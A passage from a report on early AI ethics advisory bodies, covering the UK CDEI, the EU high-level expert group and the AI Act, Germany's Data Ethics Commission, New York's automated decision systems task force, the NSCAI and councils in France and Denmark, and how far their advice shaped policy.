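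The centre can't easily be credited with those jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an industry that grew up around AISI and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The CDEI's roadmap came almost two years before either, so the centre saw the need early, but companies buying more AI would probably have wanted someone to check it anyway. A line of government policy, however, can be traced to the CDEI, and the same staff carried it from one unit to the next. With DSIT gone, that policy has no obvious owner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to take the lead, but ministers would have to widen its remit.

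### Asking the public

Most of the centre's projects included research on public opinion. For the targeting review, the polling company Ipsos MORI held two days of discussion with 147 people in seven places and surveyed about 2,200 adults. Most people wanted more control over targeting but did not want it stopped. For the bias review, the centre polled people before and after the exam row. Among those who knew that algorithms helped make decisions about people, the share who objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose only from 19% to 23%.

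The centre turned this into a regular national survey, the Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, whose fourth round came out in December 2024, a month before the unit closed.

A survey contains no recommendations, so its influence depends on who uses the answers. The best example of such use is the transparency standard. Computer Weekly's *CDEI* reported that when the centre tested ideas for the standard on members of the public, few knew much about government algorithms, but participants wanted clear and simple information. The short first tier of each record meets that request.

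### Compulsion, money or a new owner

The register grew mostly because publication became compulsory, but not immediately. Voluntary publication produced six records in more than two years, and the announcement of the requirement in February 2024 led to almost no new ones for nine months. The first large batch came after officials had spent months helping departments to list their tools, and a few weeks after Kyle's embarrassing interview. The spending rule and the deadline followed in 2025. If nobody had followed up on the requirement, it would probably have produced few records, as the voluntary version did.

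The change of owner mattered less than it might seem, because the December 2024 batch appeared before GDS took over the team in January 2025. The Central Digital and Data Office had also been involved since 2021, and it could not get departments to volunteer either. But once the CDEI's successor unit had gone, GDS gave the standard a permanent team that could keep pressing departments for records.

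Funding played no visible part in the register's growth. It was more important for assurance, where the government cannot create a market by order but can pay companies to develop better methods. The assurance work therefore depends on the next budget. The transparency standard also depends on ministers, because government policy, not an act of Parliament, requires its use. A later government could drop that requirement as easily as Whittingdale dropped the plan for a statutory CDEI.

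## Two expert groups with an end date: the European Union and Germany

Unlike the British transparency rule, much of what the European Union's expert group recommended is now in a statute, the EU AI Act. The act's first draft appeared nine months after the group closed. A German commission with a similar remit finished before the EU group did, and some of its ideas probably reached the act too.

### The EU's fifty-two experts

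The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. Its 52 members came from 28 countries. Metzinger (2019), in slides for a panel at the European Parliament, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 members from industry, half the group, and four experts in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, and one of SAP's AI specialists was also a member. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

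The group's entry in the register of expert groups, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes it as informal and temporary. Its listed tasks included helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals.

The Commission first asked for two reports: ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments. The group had nine months to finish the guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members had to seek consensus but could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, though none did.

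### From voluntary guidelines to a request for law

The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines, which companies could ignore without penalty, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group derived seven requirements from four broad principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and used the requirements to write a list of questions for developers. One requirement is accountability, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises as meaning that outsiders can audit a system's algorithms, data and design, and that people it harms can seek redress.

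The same 52-member group went further in its second report, released in June 2019, within three months of its voluntary guidelines. The report's 33 recommendations included a risk-based system of AI governance and a full mapping of the relevant EU laws, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. For AI that could significantly affect people's lives, the group asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and checks before use. Smuha points out that this meant turning requirements from the guidelines into binding rules.

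The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, and the group closed on the new end date. The group used the extra year to test the list of questions with more than 350 stakeholders. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the group presented the revised version, a self-assessment checklist, on 17 July 2020. Its last report applied the June 2019 recommendations to manufacturing, healthcare and the public sector. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) summarised that report as finding that citizens were "well protected" and that the main obstacles were a lack of skills, shared data and digital infrastructure.

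### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger, who represented European universities in the group, told Klöver and Fanta how the guidelines had lost their "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. The two held several workshops, and their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. By Metzinger's account, industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document.

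Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, also spoke to the same journalists. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. She had called the guidelines a breakthrough by a "very diverse" group on the day they came out, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

The public draft shows that the retreat had begun by December 2018. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) covered Metzinger's four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns", with a notice that members had not agreed how serious the concerns were. The wording was already cautious. The AI HLEG wrote, for instance, that scoring endangers freedom and autonomy "especially when used not in accordance with fundamental rights", which falls well short of calling for a ban.

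Industry was not responsible for every cut. The draft also had a passage on long-term risks, such as conscious machines and AI that improves itself beyond human control, which the final version reduced to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Smuha confirms that the argument lasted until the final hour of the last meeting, and writes that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points.

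In the slides, Metzinger also counted debates meant only to delay regulation as ethics washing. In the op-ed that made the charge, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" (extracts appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*). He thought only the next Commission could now realistically draw convincing red lines.

Other members partly disagreed. In *A human centric approach to AI*, Hasselbalch judged the negotiation a success and thought it too simple to describe it as industry against civil society. But she wrote that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation because an ethics guideline was not enough. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, supported the guidelines as a first step in *Laying down the law on AI*. Smuha replied that the Commission had ordered non-binding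 guidelines, so critics who disliked that should have blamed the Commission. She also noted that, under the final text, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and developers should not proceed where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

That last sentence does limit companies in principle, but it names no product or practice, and a company can nearly always argue that its trade-off is acceptable. Metzinger was right that the text had lost something important. There is also some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which suited companies that wanted no new laws. But the pause lasted only months, and the recommendations still came out the following June.

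### Germany's commission and its five levels

Germany's Justice and Interior ministries hosted the 16-member Data Ethics Commission. The federal government asked the commission about AI, the use of data, and predictions and decisions made by algorithms. The commission delivered its opinion on 23 October 2019, about seven weeks after its one-year deadline, and then disbanded.

The opinion contained 75 recommendations. On data, the commission rejected the idea that people should own their data as property, and preferred to give them rights over how others use it. On algorithms, it wanted the strictness of the rules to depend on a system's "criticality", which combines how severe the possible harm is with how likely it is. The assessment covers the whole arrangement in which people use the software, as well as the code. The commission proposed five levels:

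1. Negligible potential for harm: no special rules.
2. Some potential for harm: duties such as transparency, a published risk assessment and inspections after release.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm: approval before use may also be necessary.
4. Serious potential for harm: regulators may also need a live connection to the system so that they can monitor it continuously.
5. Untenable potential for harm: a partial or complete ban.

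A program that only checks whether an application form is complete would be at level 1. Software that estimates whether a person will repay a debt could belong at any of the higher levels, depending on its use. If a shop uses it only to decide which customers may pay by invoice, a wrong estimate is a nuisance, because the customer can still pay by card. That suggests level 2, and the shop might have to disclose that it scores people. If a bank uses the same estimate to refuse mortgages, an error can prevent a family from buying a home, which suggests level 3 and perhaps official approval in advance. If one company supplied scores to almost every bank, a person with a wrong score could be refused by nearly all of them, so the system would move to level 4. If a government combined the scores with records of people's private behaviour to rank its citizens, the system would belong at level 5.

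The first four cases could all use the same method of calculation, so the commission did not try to regulate a technique. A practical weakness of the scheme is that somebody has to decide where level 2 ends and level 3 begins for every product, and the shop and the regulator may well disagree.

The commission's central proposal combined an EU regulation setting general rules for algorithmic systems with national laws for particular sectors.

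### What reached the AI Act

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for a few others and leaves most AI alone. The seven requirements of 2019 appear mainly in the duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main provisions of the AI Act | What happened to it |
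|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a system, override it and stop it | Taken over and made binding |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9: risk management | Taken over; Article 9 also follows EU product safety law |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of the data used to train and test a system | Data quality taken over; privacy left mostly to existing law |
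| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and instructions; Article 50: disclosure to the public | Taken over and split up |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in data; Article 27: some users must assess effects on rights | Narrowed; inclusive design is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: voluntary codes of conduct | Mostly left voluntary |
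| Accountability | Articles 17 and 43: quality management and assessment before sale | Changed into the procedures of product law |

Requirements that an engineer can document and an inspector can check became duties for high-risk systems, while the broader social aims mostly stayed voluntary. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, argue that the guidelines already put industry's demands above those of ethics, and that the term "trustworthy AI" was open enough for lawyers, ethicists and companies all to accept. But they also call the guidelines the political forerunner of the EU's later laws.

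The German levels match the Act less closely.

| German level | Nearest category in the AI Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | AI with no specific duties | Very similar |
| 2. Some | Disclosure duties in Article 50 | Article 50 covers listed cases, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and does not measure potential harm |
| 3. Regular or significant | High-risk systems, Article 6 | Most makers assess their own systems, without official approval |
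| 4. Serious | Also high-risk systems | The Act has no separate level and no live monitoring by regulators |
| 5. Untenable | Banned practices, Article 5 | Same idea, but the EU's institutions negotiated their own list |

In the lending example, the shop, the bank and the dominant scoring company would normally all be in the high-risk category, because the Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness. The software's supplier would have to meet Articles 9 to 15 and declare that it had. A list is easier to apply than the German scale, since nobody has to measure the potential for harm first. It is also cruder, because the shop's software has to meet the same standards as the software of the company on which every bank depends.

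Some of the Act has a different origin. The safety marking, the assessment before sale and the market inspectors come from the EU's rules for products such as machinery and toys. Member states and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the 2021 proposal during negotiations. Neither expert group had proposed anything like it. The Commission's AI Office enforces the chapter.

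Two of Metzinger's four red lines became bans in the Act, one fairly firm and the other with large exceptions. Article 5 bans social scoring, by companies as well as public authorities, where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as terrorist threats and searches for missing people. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI that would otherwise be concealed. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament campaigned for prohibitions after a White Paper had proposed none, and they probably deserve more credit for the bans than the expert group does.

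### Later dates for the strictest rules

The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties, which contain most of what the EU took from the guidelines, were due to follow in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit. But the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement to move the date to December 2027 for those uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The agreement also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

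On that timetable, companies do not have to comply until more than eight and a half years after the expert group published its requirements. This partly supports the charge of delay, but the group contributed little to the later part of it. By 2025 the Commission was worried about the burden on European companies, and nobody was proposing an ethics code instead of the Act.

### Whether the Commission needed the advice

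Perhaps the Commission would have written the same law without either group. Stix records that the European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be the Commission's president, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. Her promise came three weeks after the expert group's recommendations, but she also needed the Parliament's votes to get the job, which is enough to explain it.

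Two members of the group, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, gave further evidence for this view in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background about two months after the White Paper. They complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without any direct input from the group. Members learned of the White Paper from the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

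Their complaint about how the Commission treated the members is believable, but the Commission could use the group's text without inviting them to a meeting. It took the guidelines into account when it set out possible legal requirements in the White Paper, including human oversight, robustness and good training data. According to the memorandum that accompanied the 2021 proposal, the requirements for high-risk systems derive from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final Act names the group in its preamble and lists all seven requirements. In early 2020, before the proposal, Belfield noted that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that the coming regulation would build on the group's work.

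This is much better evidence of influence than there is for the CDEI's targeting review, because it includes both the legal provisions and official documents that credit the source. But it shows only that the group supplied the list of requirements for high-risk systems. Even without the group, the EU would almost certainly have passed an AI law in the early 2020s, and that law would probably have looked like product safety law. Officials could have assembled a similar list from existing privacy law and the principles that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. But they would have had to defend that list against companies that had not already signed it.

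The German commission's influence is less certain. The White Paper mentioned the commission's five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, as an example of what member states were considering, and warned that separate national rules could divide the EU's market. Its own plan had only two risk levels. The 2021 proposal had a wider range, with bans at the top and light disclosure duties below the high-risk category, which brought it closer to the German scheme. However, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had also called the two-level plan too crude, as had many others, and the AI HLEG had recommended a risk-based approach four months before the German opinion appeared.

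Timing helped both groups. In 2019 the Commission was preparing to legislate but had not yet drafted any articles, and the department that ran the expert group also went on to write the Act. Its officials needed a list of requirements and already had one that companies, academics and consumer organisations had all accepted, so it did not matter that the group had closed by then. The timing was worse for the CDEI's targeting review, because British ministers had already decided the main features of their bill.

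The expert group had also recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. The AI Act gave the group's list of requirements a ready use, but the professorships needed money that no budget had set aside. By April 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were complaining that the Commission had ignored the proposal.

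## Three American bodies created by law

American legislatures created three advisory bodies with the statutory basis that the CDEI never got: New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the National AI Advisory Committee. A statute guaranteed less than British ministers had hoped in 2018. New York's task force could not get a list of the systems it was supposed to advise on, while Congress adopted some of the NSCAI's proposals before the commission had finished its final report. These outcomes differed mainly because of who chose the members and who wanted the results.

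### New York's task force, 2018 to 2019

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of programs they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He had been unable to answer residents' questions about decisions that involved such programs. City officials replied that the plan might be unworkable and that people could game the systems once they understood them.

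The bill shrank over the next four months, as Richardson (2019) recounts in *Confronting Black Boxes*. One draft would have set up a task force and made the mayor publish a list of every automated decision system the city used, with the purpose of each. In December the sponsors removed all the disclosure duties and kept only the task force. The council passed that version 47–0, and it became law in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

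The New York City Council's *Local Law 49 of 2018* (2018) gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects:

- which of the city's systems needed oversight
- how a person could get an explanation of a decision
- how the city could find out whether a system put groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people at a disadvantage
- what to do for people harmed by such a system
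- how to tell the public what each system did
- whether the city could archive systems and their data

The mayor appointed the chair and all the members. The law gave the task force no budget, no staff and no right to see documents. It stated that nobody had to follow the recommendations, or disclose trade secrets or information that might interfere with police work. The task force had to dissolve 60 days after it delivered its report.

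De Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. It had 17 members and three co-chairs, all unpaid. The co-chairs all worked for the city. Six agencies, including the police, had seats alongside academics and civil rights advocates, so the people asking for information about the city's systems served with the people who ran them.

### The list the city would not produce

The task force spent much of its first year on the meaning of "automated decision system". The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that helps to make a decision. According to the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), this arguably included a spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it covered every important tool, while others thought it would create too much paperwork for agencies. The members never agreed on a replacement.

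Real examples might have helped, but the city did not supply them. On 4 April 2019, eleven months after their appointment, two of the academic members complained publicly. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) said that members had asked many times and that the city had "not identified even a single system". The day before the hearing, officials had suggested that two examples might follow at some point. The city cited privacy and security as its reasons. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these mattered, but argued that nobody could weigh them against openness without basic facts about the systems.

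They had also helped develop a standard form for agencies to describe each tool. The city had the task force drop the forms at the start of 2019, for reasons the two members said were unclear. They asked the council to press the city for information and, if that failed, to amend the law to give members legal authority to request it.

At the same hearing, Jeff Thamkittikasem, the task force's chair and a senior official in the mayor's administration, confirmed that the city did not plan to produce a list for the task force or the public. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

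According to the final report, the city's lawyers did eventually clear four examples for members to review, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Officials had decided which examples the members could see.

The four tools did not include a machine-learning model that the city's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, uses to rank open cases by the likelihood that a child will suffer severe abuse in the next two years. The agency investigates about 50,000 cases a year and has enough senior reviewers to take a second look at about 3,000, so the reviewers start with the highest-ranked cases. It first used the model in May 2018, the month in which de Blasio appointed the task force, whose members included one of the agency's deputy commissioners. With this example, members could have discussed whether a family should be told about its ranking, or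 how to check whether the model ranked poor families too high. Instead, they had to write about explanations and discrimination mostly in general terms.

### Two reports

The mayor published the official report on 19 November 2019. Its main proposal was a central "Organizational Structure" that would write policies for agencies, decide which systems deserved most attention, publish information about them where the law allowed, and take questions from the public. Some task force members wanted this office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report did not recommend them. The task force explained that it had sometimes chosen a general recommendation over a more specific one to reach consensus. It left most of the detailed questions to the proposed office, unlike the EU's expert group, which also worked by consensus.

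*Confronting Black Boxes*, the "shadow report", followed on 4 December. AI Now published it with contributions from lawyers and researchers at several civil rights organisations. They wrote it before the official report came out, so it was not a review of that report. Nor was it a minority report by members, although it is often described as a dissent and one task force member, Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, endorsed it. It is still the fullest account of how the task force worked, but it comes from a coalition that had campaigned for disclosure since 2017. Stoyanovich and Barocas support its account of the central point, the missing list, and the official report does not contradict it.

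### What the city did next

De Blasio accepted a reduced version of the proposed central office. On the day the report appeared, he signed *Executive Order No. 50* (2019), which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer to write guidelines and advise agencies. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Rashida Richardson, the editor of the shadow report, dismissed the post as a way for the city "to seem like they did something".

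The post had no statutory basis and lasted a little over two years. Mayor Eric Adams's *Executive Order 3* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2022) abolished it in January 2022, the month he took office, and moved its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation.

The council had meanwhile returned to the idea it gave up in 2017. A week after the official report, Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual reports on agencies' automated systems, and it became Local Law 35. The Office of Technology and Innovation collects the reports, and its definition avoids the spreadsheet problem. A tool counts only if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives these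 totals:

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

New York now publishes much of what the task force asked for, including the description of the child welfare model. The task force can take only limited credit for this. It recommended that agencies report on their most important systems, but the council had already considered a public list and dropped it from the bill that created the task force. The charge that advisory bodies delay regulation has some merit here, since the first report under the new law covered a year that began four years after the task force law took effect.

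The list also depends on agencies' honesty and diligence. In 2025, 39 of the 58 agencies that took part reported no tools, and the police department reported three. City & State (2023), a New York politics news outlet, reported that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, had audited four city agencies and found that none had a formal policy for tracking what its AI tools were for or what they did. His follow-up in August 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partly carried out each of the first audit's three recommendations, and still lacked rules for approving tools and for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

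In November 2025 the council passed three stronger bills, together called the GUARD Act, the first by 48 votes to none. They create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, require citywide standards for fairness, privacy and transparency, and make the office publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office will assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, take complaints and carry out "corrective action". The office resembles the central one the task force proposed, and has some of the authority the task force's members could not agree on. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected in City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) that the bills did not spell out the standards or the criteria for audits.

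The office was due by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that the city's budget included $1.4 million for six staff but found no sign that the office existed. By late August, City Hall would say only that the work was moving ahead, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Nine months after the council's unanimous vote, the city still had no working office. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has a senior technology adviser, Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who apparently edited the shadow report. She may now have more influence over the city's policy than the task force ever had.

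### The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

The NSCAI only partly belongs among the first AI ethics bodies, because its remit was security. In section 1051 of the 2018 defence act, Congress asked it how the United States should develop AI to meet its defence needs, and listed ethics as one of several subjects, along with foreign competition, research funding, the workforce and the laws of war.

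The act provided for 15 commissioners. The Democratic and Republican leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of them, the Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. Congress allowed the commission up to $10 million from the 2019 defence budget, several times what the CDEI had for its first full year. The money paid for full-time staff, and government agencies lent more. Congress later extended the commission's term, and it closed on 1 October 2021, seven months after delivering a final report of more than 750 pages.

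The commission sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, before its final report and in time for that year's defence bill. It also published draft legislative text that committee staff could paste into a bill and edit. The draft text helped because a general recommendation, such as "improve coordination", leaves somebody else to decide which official gets which duty and which existing law has to change, and busy committee staff may never get round to it. The defence bill was an unusually reliable vehicle because Congress passes one every year, and the committee leaders who had chosen most of the commissioners had a large say in what went into it.

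The number of the commission's recommendations that became law depends on how one counts partial adoption. The commission proposed that the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress moved the post up in the defence act of January 2021, but only to report to the Deputy Secretary. The same act set up a task force to plan a national research resource that would give academics access to computing power and data. The commission had recommended such a resource, but so had universities, led by Stanford. A strict count might therefore exclude both provisions.

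Draft text makes a law easier to pass, but the commission still had less success when it asked for large sums. It wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and the budgets of the next three years fell far short of that. It also proposed a new academy to train digital specialists for the civil service, which Congress did not create while the commission existed. The 720 professorships proposed by the EU group had not been created either.

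Much of the criticism concerned the commissioners' ties to technology companies. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google and still owned a large stake in its parent company. Four other commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sold or hoped to sell computing services to the Pentagon. They knew the technology well, but their companies stood to gain from the spending they recommended. The commission also closed its early meetings to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it had to hold open meetings and publish its papers. By then, the commission had sent Congress its first proposals for that year's bill.

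The commission's remit affected its ethics, as its position on weapons shows. The NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, one of Metzinger's red lines, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. It argued that properly tested weapons could be lawful if a human commander authorised their use, but wanted the United States to declare that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. A body with more human rights lawyers and fewer defence specialists would probably have reached a different view on the ban, but fewer members of the armed services committees might have accepted its advice.

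### The National AI Advisory Committee

The defence act of January 2021 also contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee to advise the President and the White House office for AI. This general advisory committee had to consider competitiveness, research and jobs, as well as whether AI was safe, fair and consistent with people's legal rights. The act also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement.

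The Commerce Department did not name the committee's first 27 members until April 2022, more than fifteen months after the act became law. They were unpaid and came from companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, was the chair, and James Manyika of Google was the vice-chair. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that later housed the American testing center for advanced AI, provided administrative support.

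The committee delivered its first annual report in May 2023 and followed it with a series of shorter papers. One of its recommendations was that agencies adopt the institute's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Biden administration already supported the framework, so agencies' later use of it is weak evidence of the committee's influence. The committee sent its reports to the White House and Congress, but nobody in either place had requested advice on a specific question or had a bill waiting for it.

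Congress gave the committee no end date and exempted it from the rule that most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. But the first members' three-year terms ended in the spring of 2025, so the committee could continue only if the Commerce Department reappointed them or found successors. The act therefore does not show whether the committee was still working in 2026, because a committee with no members can remain in the statute book for years, much as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment has done since it lost its funding in 1995.

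### What the statutes provided

| | New York task force | NSCAI | National AI Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Until 60 days after its report | Until a fixed date, which Congress postponed | No end date |
| Money and staff | None in the law; city employees helped | Its own budget and full-time staff | Unpaid members; support from the Commerce Department |
| Who chose the members | The mayor | Mostly leaders of congressional committees | The Secretary of Commerce |
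| Access to information | No right to any; the city chose four examples | Staff on loan from government agencies | No power to demand records |
| Main readers | The mayor and the council's speaker | The committees that wrote the defence bill | The President and the White House AI office |

Both bodies with end dates served their full terms, so durability does not explain why one had so much more influence than the other. The NSCAI's funding helped, because unpaid volunteers could hardly have drafted so much legislation. But money would not have got New York's members their list, because they had to advise on systems belonging to the same administration that appointed them, ran their meetings and could refuse their requests. The NSCAI mostly advised on what the government should build or buy next, and could do much of that work without forcing any agency to reveal how it treated the public.

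## Advisory councils in France, Denmark and Singapore

France's permanent committee on digital ethics existed in law for more than fifteen months before it gained members besides its chair in September 2025. Denmark's Data Ethics Council, which dates from 2019, was still publishing and holding conferences in September 2026. The status of Singapore's council is unclear, although the regulator that worked with it has continued the same work. All three governments intended their councils to be permanent sources of advice, but none established its council by statute.

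### France: a pilot, then a long wait

In 2019 the French government had the national bioethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), set up a pilot committee on digital ethics. The CCNE was unusually secure. According to the timeline in its *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*, it turned forty in 2023 and has been an independent public institution since 2017. A 2011 act requires it to organise public debates before any revision of the bioethics laws, so Parliament regularly needs it. The pilot committee had no such task, but it could use the CCNE's staff and reputation.

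Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist, led the pilot committee. At the Prime Minister's request, it published opinions on chatbots, automated vehicles and, jointly with the CCNE, AI in medical diagnosis. Early in 2023 the digital minister requested another on generative AI, which the committee delivered that summer.

It is hard to find a decision that these opinions changed. The chatbot opinion of November 2021 recommended that people know when they are talking to a machine, but the European Commission had proposed requiring this in its draft AI Act seven months earlier. In September 2023, less than three months after the opinion on generative AI, the government appointed a separate commission to advise on AI strategy, with an economist as one of its two chairs. Ministers seem to have consulted the committee on ethics but sought advice on investment and industry elsewhere.

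They did think the pilot was worth continuing. A decree of 23 May 2024 created the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). CCNE du Numérique's press release, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), called France the first nation with such a committee, although Denmark had already had a data ethics council for five years. In a statement on the decree, the CCNE (2024) promised to give the new committee administrative, technical and logistical help and to issue joint opinions with it on shared subjects. It also thanked the pilot's members, whose work had ended.

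Nobody replaced them for over a year. Kirchner became chair in February 2025, the month France hosted an international AI summit, but the CCNEN (2025) said only that a decree would soon name the other twenty members. The French Premier ministre's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025) appointed them only in September, after ministers proposed candidates for their knowledge of digital ethics. They come from research, technology, law, economics, philosophy, health, voluntary associations and industry, according to the CCNEN's *Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres* (2025).

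France had three prime ministers in those fifteen months, and the last, François Bayrou, lost a confidence vote four days after the decree. Political turmoil explains much of the delay, but those governments still organised a summit for dozens of countries, so the committee was evidently not a priority. The American advisory committee created by Congress had waited about as long for its first members, which suggests that a stronger legal basis would not have shortened the delay much. A stronger legal basis would matter more if a government wanted to close the committee, since a prime minister can repeal a decree with another decree.

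### Denmark: seven years and several homes

The temporary Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics proposed the permanent Danish council in *Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018). The council was one of nine recommendations, along with an ethics oath, a data ethics seal and a declaration of companies' data ethics policies. The proposed declaration led to a legal duty, and since 2021 Danish accounting law has required large companies to report on their data ethics policy or explain why they have none.

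The council's founding document is a government mandate of 30 January 2019, Finansministeriet's *Kommissorium for Dataetisk Råd* (2019), which the finance ministry published. It provided for twelve members:

- a chair, whom the justice minister chose after consulting the business and innovation ministers
- nine members, three chosen by each of those ministers
- two members whom parliament's legal affairs committee nominated and the justice minister appointed.

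Members served four-year terms and could serve a second. Ministers were to choose them above all for practical knowledge of technology in public administration or business, so that the council could give decision-makers concrete help. Later appointees included the chief executive of a local authority and the deputy head of the trade union confederation, according to *Kommunaldirektør udnævnt til medlem af Dataetisk Råd*, a report by the municipal news service DKNYT. The chair, Johan Busse, had spent fifteen years as Copenhagen's citizens' adviser, an official who handles complaints against the city.

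The council advises parliament, ministers and public authorities. It can choose its own subjects, and the government can ask it for an opinion. It reports to the government once a year, but its mandate does not require anyone to reply. The council may not rule on individual cases or decide whether someone has broken the law, which is the data protection regulator's job.

Despite that restriction, the council may discuss a technology in general while a case about it is under way. In Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a press release on algorithmic bias, the council returned to a tool that the Danish employment agency had used to estimate which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a long time. The tool took account of whether a person was of "non-Western origin". Denmark's equal treatment board had found in 2022 that this was not unlawful discrimination.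 The council used the case to argue that a lawful system is not necessarily ethical.

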